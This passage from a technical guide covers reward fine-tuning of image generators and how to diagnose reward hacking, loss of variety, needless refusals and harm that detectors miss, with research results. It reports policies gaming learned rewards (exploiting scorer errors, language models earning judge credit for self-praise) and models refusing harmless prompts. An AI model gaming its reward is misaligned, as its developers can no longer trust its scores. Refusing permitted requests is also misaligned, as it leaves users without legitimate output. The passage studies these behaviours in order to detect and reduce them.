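
| Generator and training reward | Match to the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, before training | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
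| 7 billion parameters, before training | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

For the small generator, adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered aesthetics from 0.61 to 0.55. Some of that aesthetic loss may be welcome, because HPS had pushed the colors too far.

HPS alone also made the small generator more realistic than it had been before training, so a developer who looked only at this benchmark would have seen no problem. The larger generator started with better pictures, but its realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 with HPS alone. Combining HPS with GDino improved the larger generator on all three measures, even without ArtifactReward, but its pictures still contained malformed objects.

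ArtifactReward is also a learned score. It ranked the malformed picture higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and a policy could learn to exploit such errors. Using ArtifactReward as a veto, as Ban and colleagues did with their fault detectors, would reduce that risk.

### Pictures that become too similar

Reward hacking can also reduce variety. Scores for single pictures don't reveal this, because sixteen copies of an excellent picture still have an excellent average score.

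In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a vision model to represent each picture as a vector, then measured variety as the average distance between the vectors of pictures generated from the same prompt. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with plain GRPO, accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.95, but variety fell from 21.84 to 15.6. The preference score HPSv3, which was not used in training, fell from 9.70 to 6.73.

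A KL penalty on every picture slows learning, so GARDO applies it to only about 10% of them, those whose training score looks suspiciously high. For each picture, it calculates the share of the batch that the picture outscores on the training reward, then subtracts the average share it outscores on two other scorers. If a picture outscores 95% of the batch on the training reward but 30% and 40% on the others, the gap is 0.60 and the penalty probably applies. If the other two shares are 90% and 80%, the gap is 0.10.

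GARDO also periodically resets the penalty's reference model to the current policy, so the penalty doesn't hold the policy back indefinitely. To encourage variety, it multiplies each positive advantage by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbor in the group. This gives good pictures more influence when they look unlike the others, without rewarding bad pictures for being unusual.

| Training on GenEval, 2,000 steps | GenEval accuracy | HPSv3 | Variety |
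|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety rule | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the accuracy of plain GRPO and ended with more variety than the starting model, but its HPSv3 score was still lower than before training. It was less successful with a different training algorithm, DiffusionNFT, where variety fell from 21.84 to 14.57, compared with 11.78 without any penalty. GARDO also relies on disagreement between scorers, so it can't detect a fault that all three miss.

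He et al. compared GARDO with a weighted sum that gave each of the two extra scorers 10% of the weight. On a text-rendering task, the main score rose more slowly with the weighted sum than with GARDO. This supports using extra scorers to decide where to apply the penalty, but the speed of learning doesn't show which method produced better pictures.

Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, make variety part of the reward. In one version, a picture's reward is lower the more it resembles the others made for the same prompt. Their methods increased variety by up to 29% compared with KL-penalized training that reached the same task reward.

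### Testing a trained model

Before training starts, the developer should set aside at least one scorer for each objective and must not use it in the reward, to filter data or to choose a checkpoint. In GARDO, for example, the aesthetic score and ImageReward decide which pictures get the penalty, so only the remaining scores are independent evidence. The held-out scorers should also have different training data and a different base model from those in the reward, so that they are less likely to share the same errors.

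The developer should then plot the training score and the independent score for each objective. A growing gap between them is the usual sign of reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with known biases in a language-model judge, such as extra credit for self-praise. After a certain point in training, the biased score kept rising while the unbiased score stalled or fell. Some affected models lost very little on Arena-Hard, a general test of chat models, so one broad benchmark is a poor substitute for separate curves.

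It also helps to look at which outputs gained reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts the outputs that a strong independent judge identifies as reward hacking. For example, if 100 of 1,000 outputs are hacks, the overall rate is 10%. If 600 of those 1,000 outputs scored higher on the training reward than the earlier model's did, and 90 of the 600 are hacks, the rate among them is 15%. The higher rate means the gains came disproportionately from bad outputs.

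Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, suggest a further test. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS and measured how far the reward dropped when they altered each picture slightly, in the direction that lowered the reward fastest. The larger the drop, the lower the pictures scored on PickScore and ImageReward, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. A large drop suggests the policy is exploiting a quirk of the reward model, since a tiny change shouldn't make a good picture bad.

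Finally, people should compare the trained model with the starting model without knowing which is which. Each comparison should use a fresh prompt, show the models in random left-right order, and ask separately about form, match to the prompt and overall preference. If people truly prefer the trained model 60% of the time, about 190 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. If the true rate is 55%, the same chance requires about 780. Some comparisons should show several pictures from each model, because raters who see only one from each can't notice a loss of variety.

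### Harm tests with harmless counterparts

A trained policy, like a reward model, needs harm tests that include harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audits language models for both harmful answers and needless refusals. XSTest and OR-Bench provide harmless prompts containing alarming words to test for needless refusals.

In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a similar test for image generators, with 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories such as violence and privacy. They also had a language model rewrite 1,800 of these prompts as harmful requests, and kept 1,785 after filtering. The refusal rates below are for older generators combined with their filters.

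| Generator | Refused harmless prompts | Refused harmful versions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| DALL-E 3, through its developer interface | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| DALL-E 3, through ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |

Across generators and broad types of harm, safer responses to harmful prompts were correlated with more refusals of harmless ones (0.898). This trade-off isn't fixed, since DALL-E 3, used through its developer interface, refused more of the harmful prompts and fewer of the harmless ones than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1-Pro. Two of the systems refused more harmless prompts about illegal activities than harmful ones. In one example, a request for a video game scene about drug smuggling failed, while a request for a realistic version succeeded.

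Refusal rates on harmless prompts would be lower for ordinary users, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model often refused. They also count a refusal only when no picture appears or the picture is completely masked. A policy trained to avoid harm may instead draw something bland, which would not count as a refusal, so the developer should also score how well its pictures match the harmless prompts.

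*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces needless refusals in language models to harmless phrases that appear in harmful training examples. For example, if "how to make" occurs mostly in dangerous requests, the model can learn to refuse in response to the phrase itself. Adding harmless examples with the same phrases worked better than adding ordinary harmless ones.

### Harm that detectors miss

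Most detectors for harmful pictures look for visible content such as nudity or gore. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study pictures that are harmful because of what they help someone do, such as a forged record or a cheerful cartoon poster with unsafe advice about medication. They gave 669 requests for such pictures to 11 recent generators, which refused only 2.45% of them on average. The highest refusal rate was 5.38%.

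The researchers then tested detectors on 500 pictures that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless pictures of the same kinds.

| Detector | Harmful pictures found |
|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | 1.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, picture only | 14.6% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% |
| Llama Guard 4, prompt and picture | 43.0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general safety policy | 62.6% |
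| GPT-5.4 with separate conditions | 90.8% |

The method in the last row looks for five ways a picture could support harm, such as faking evidence or imitating an official source. For each, it checks whether the picture has the relevant content, whether the harm is substantial and whether the visual form supports it. It allows exceptions, for example when the context neutralizes the harm. The method flagged none of the 200 harmless pictures, but that result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%, which would matter where harmful pictures are rare.

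Across the 11 generators, those that followed the prompts more closely also produced the requested harm more fully, with a correlation of 0.96. A correlation across so few generators doesn't establish the cause, but better text and layout clearly make a forged document more convincing. Rewarding prompt faithfulness could therefore make a policy more harmful in this way, while a nudity detector shows no change. Zhu and colleagues measured how usable the pictures appeared, but not how often people request them or what harm follows.

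### When the average hides severe harm

An average can hide severe harm in an evaluation, just as it can under a limit on average harm. In the invented example below, each model makes 10,000 pictures. The reward weights preference and fidelity at 0.4 each and harmlessness at 0.2. A severely harmful picture scores 0 for harmlessness.

| Measure | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Average preference | 0.60 | 0.70 |
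| Average fidelity | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Harmlessness of the other pictures | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Severely harmful pictures | 100 (1%) | 200 (2%) |
| Average harmlessness | 0.941 | 0.951 |
| Combined reward | 0.708 | 0.770 |

The number of severely harmful pictures has doubled from 100 to 200, yet every average score has improved, including harmlessness, because a small gain on the other 9,800 pictures outweighs the 100 additional severe cases. Those 100 cases lower the combined reward by only about 0.002, while the improvements in preference and fidelity add 0.06.

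The developer should plot the rate of severe harm as a separate curve and have people check both the flagged pictures and a random sample of the rest. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% requires about 2,300 pictures from each model. If targeted prompts raise the rates to 10% and 20%, about 200 from each are enough.

### Symptoms, causes and next checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
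|---|---|---|
| Oversaturated images | The preference model gives higher scores to vivid colors | Reduce the saturation of some pictures and score them again. Compare the result with blind human votes. |
| Malformed parts | No reward reliably penalizes them | Score pairs that differ in this fault. If accuracy is near 50%, add a fault detector. |
| Needless refusals | The harmful training examples share phrases with harmless requests | Test harmless and harmful prompts that contain the same phrases. |
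| Bland outputs | The policy avoids harm by leaving out detail, or has lost variety | Measure the match to harmless prompts and the variety within each prompt, then compare earlier checkpoints. |
| A stalled objective | Its scores are nearly all tied, or another reward works against it | Look at the spread of its scores within each group, then at its covariance with the combined reward. |
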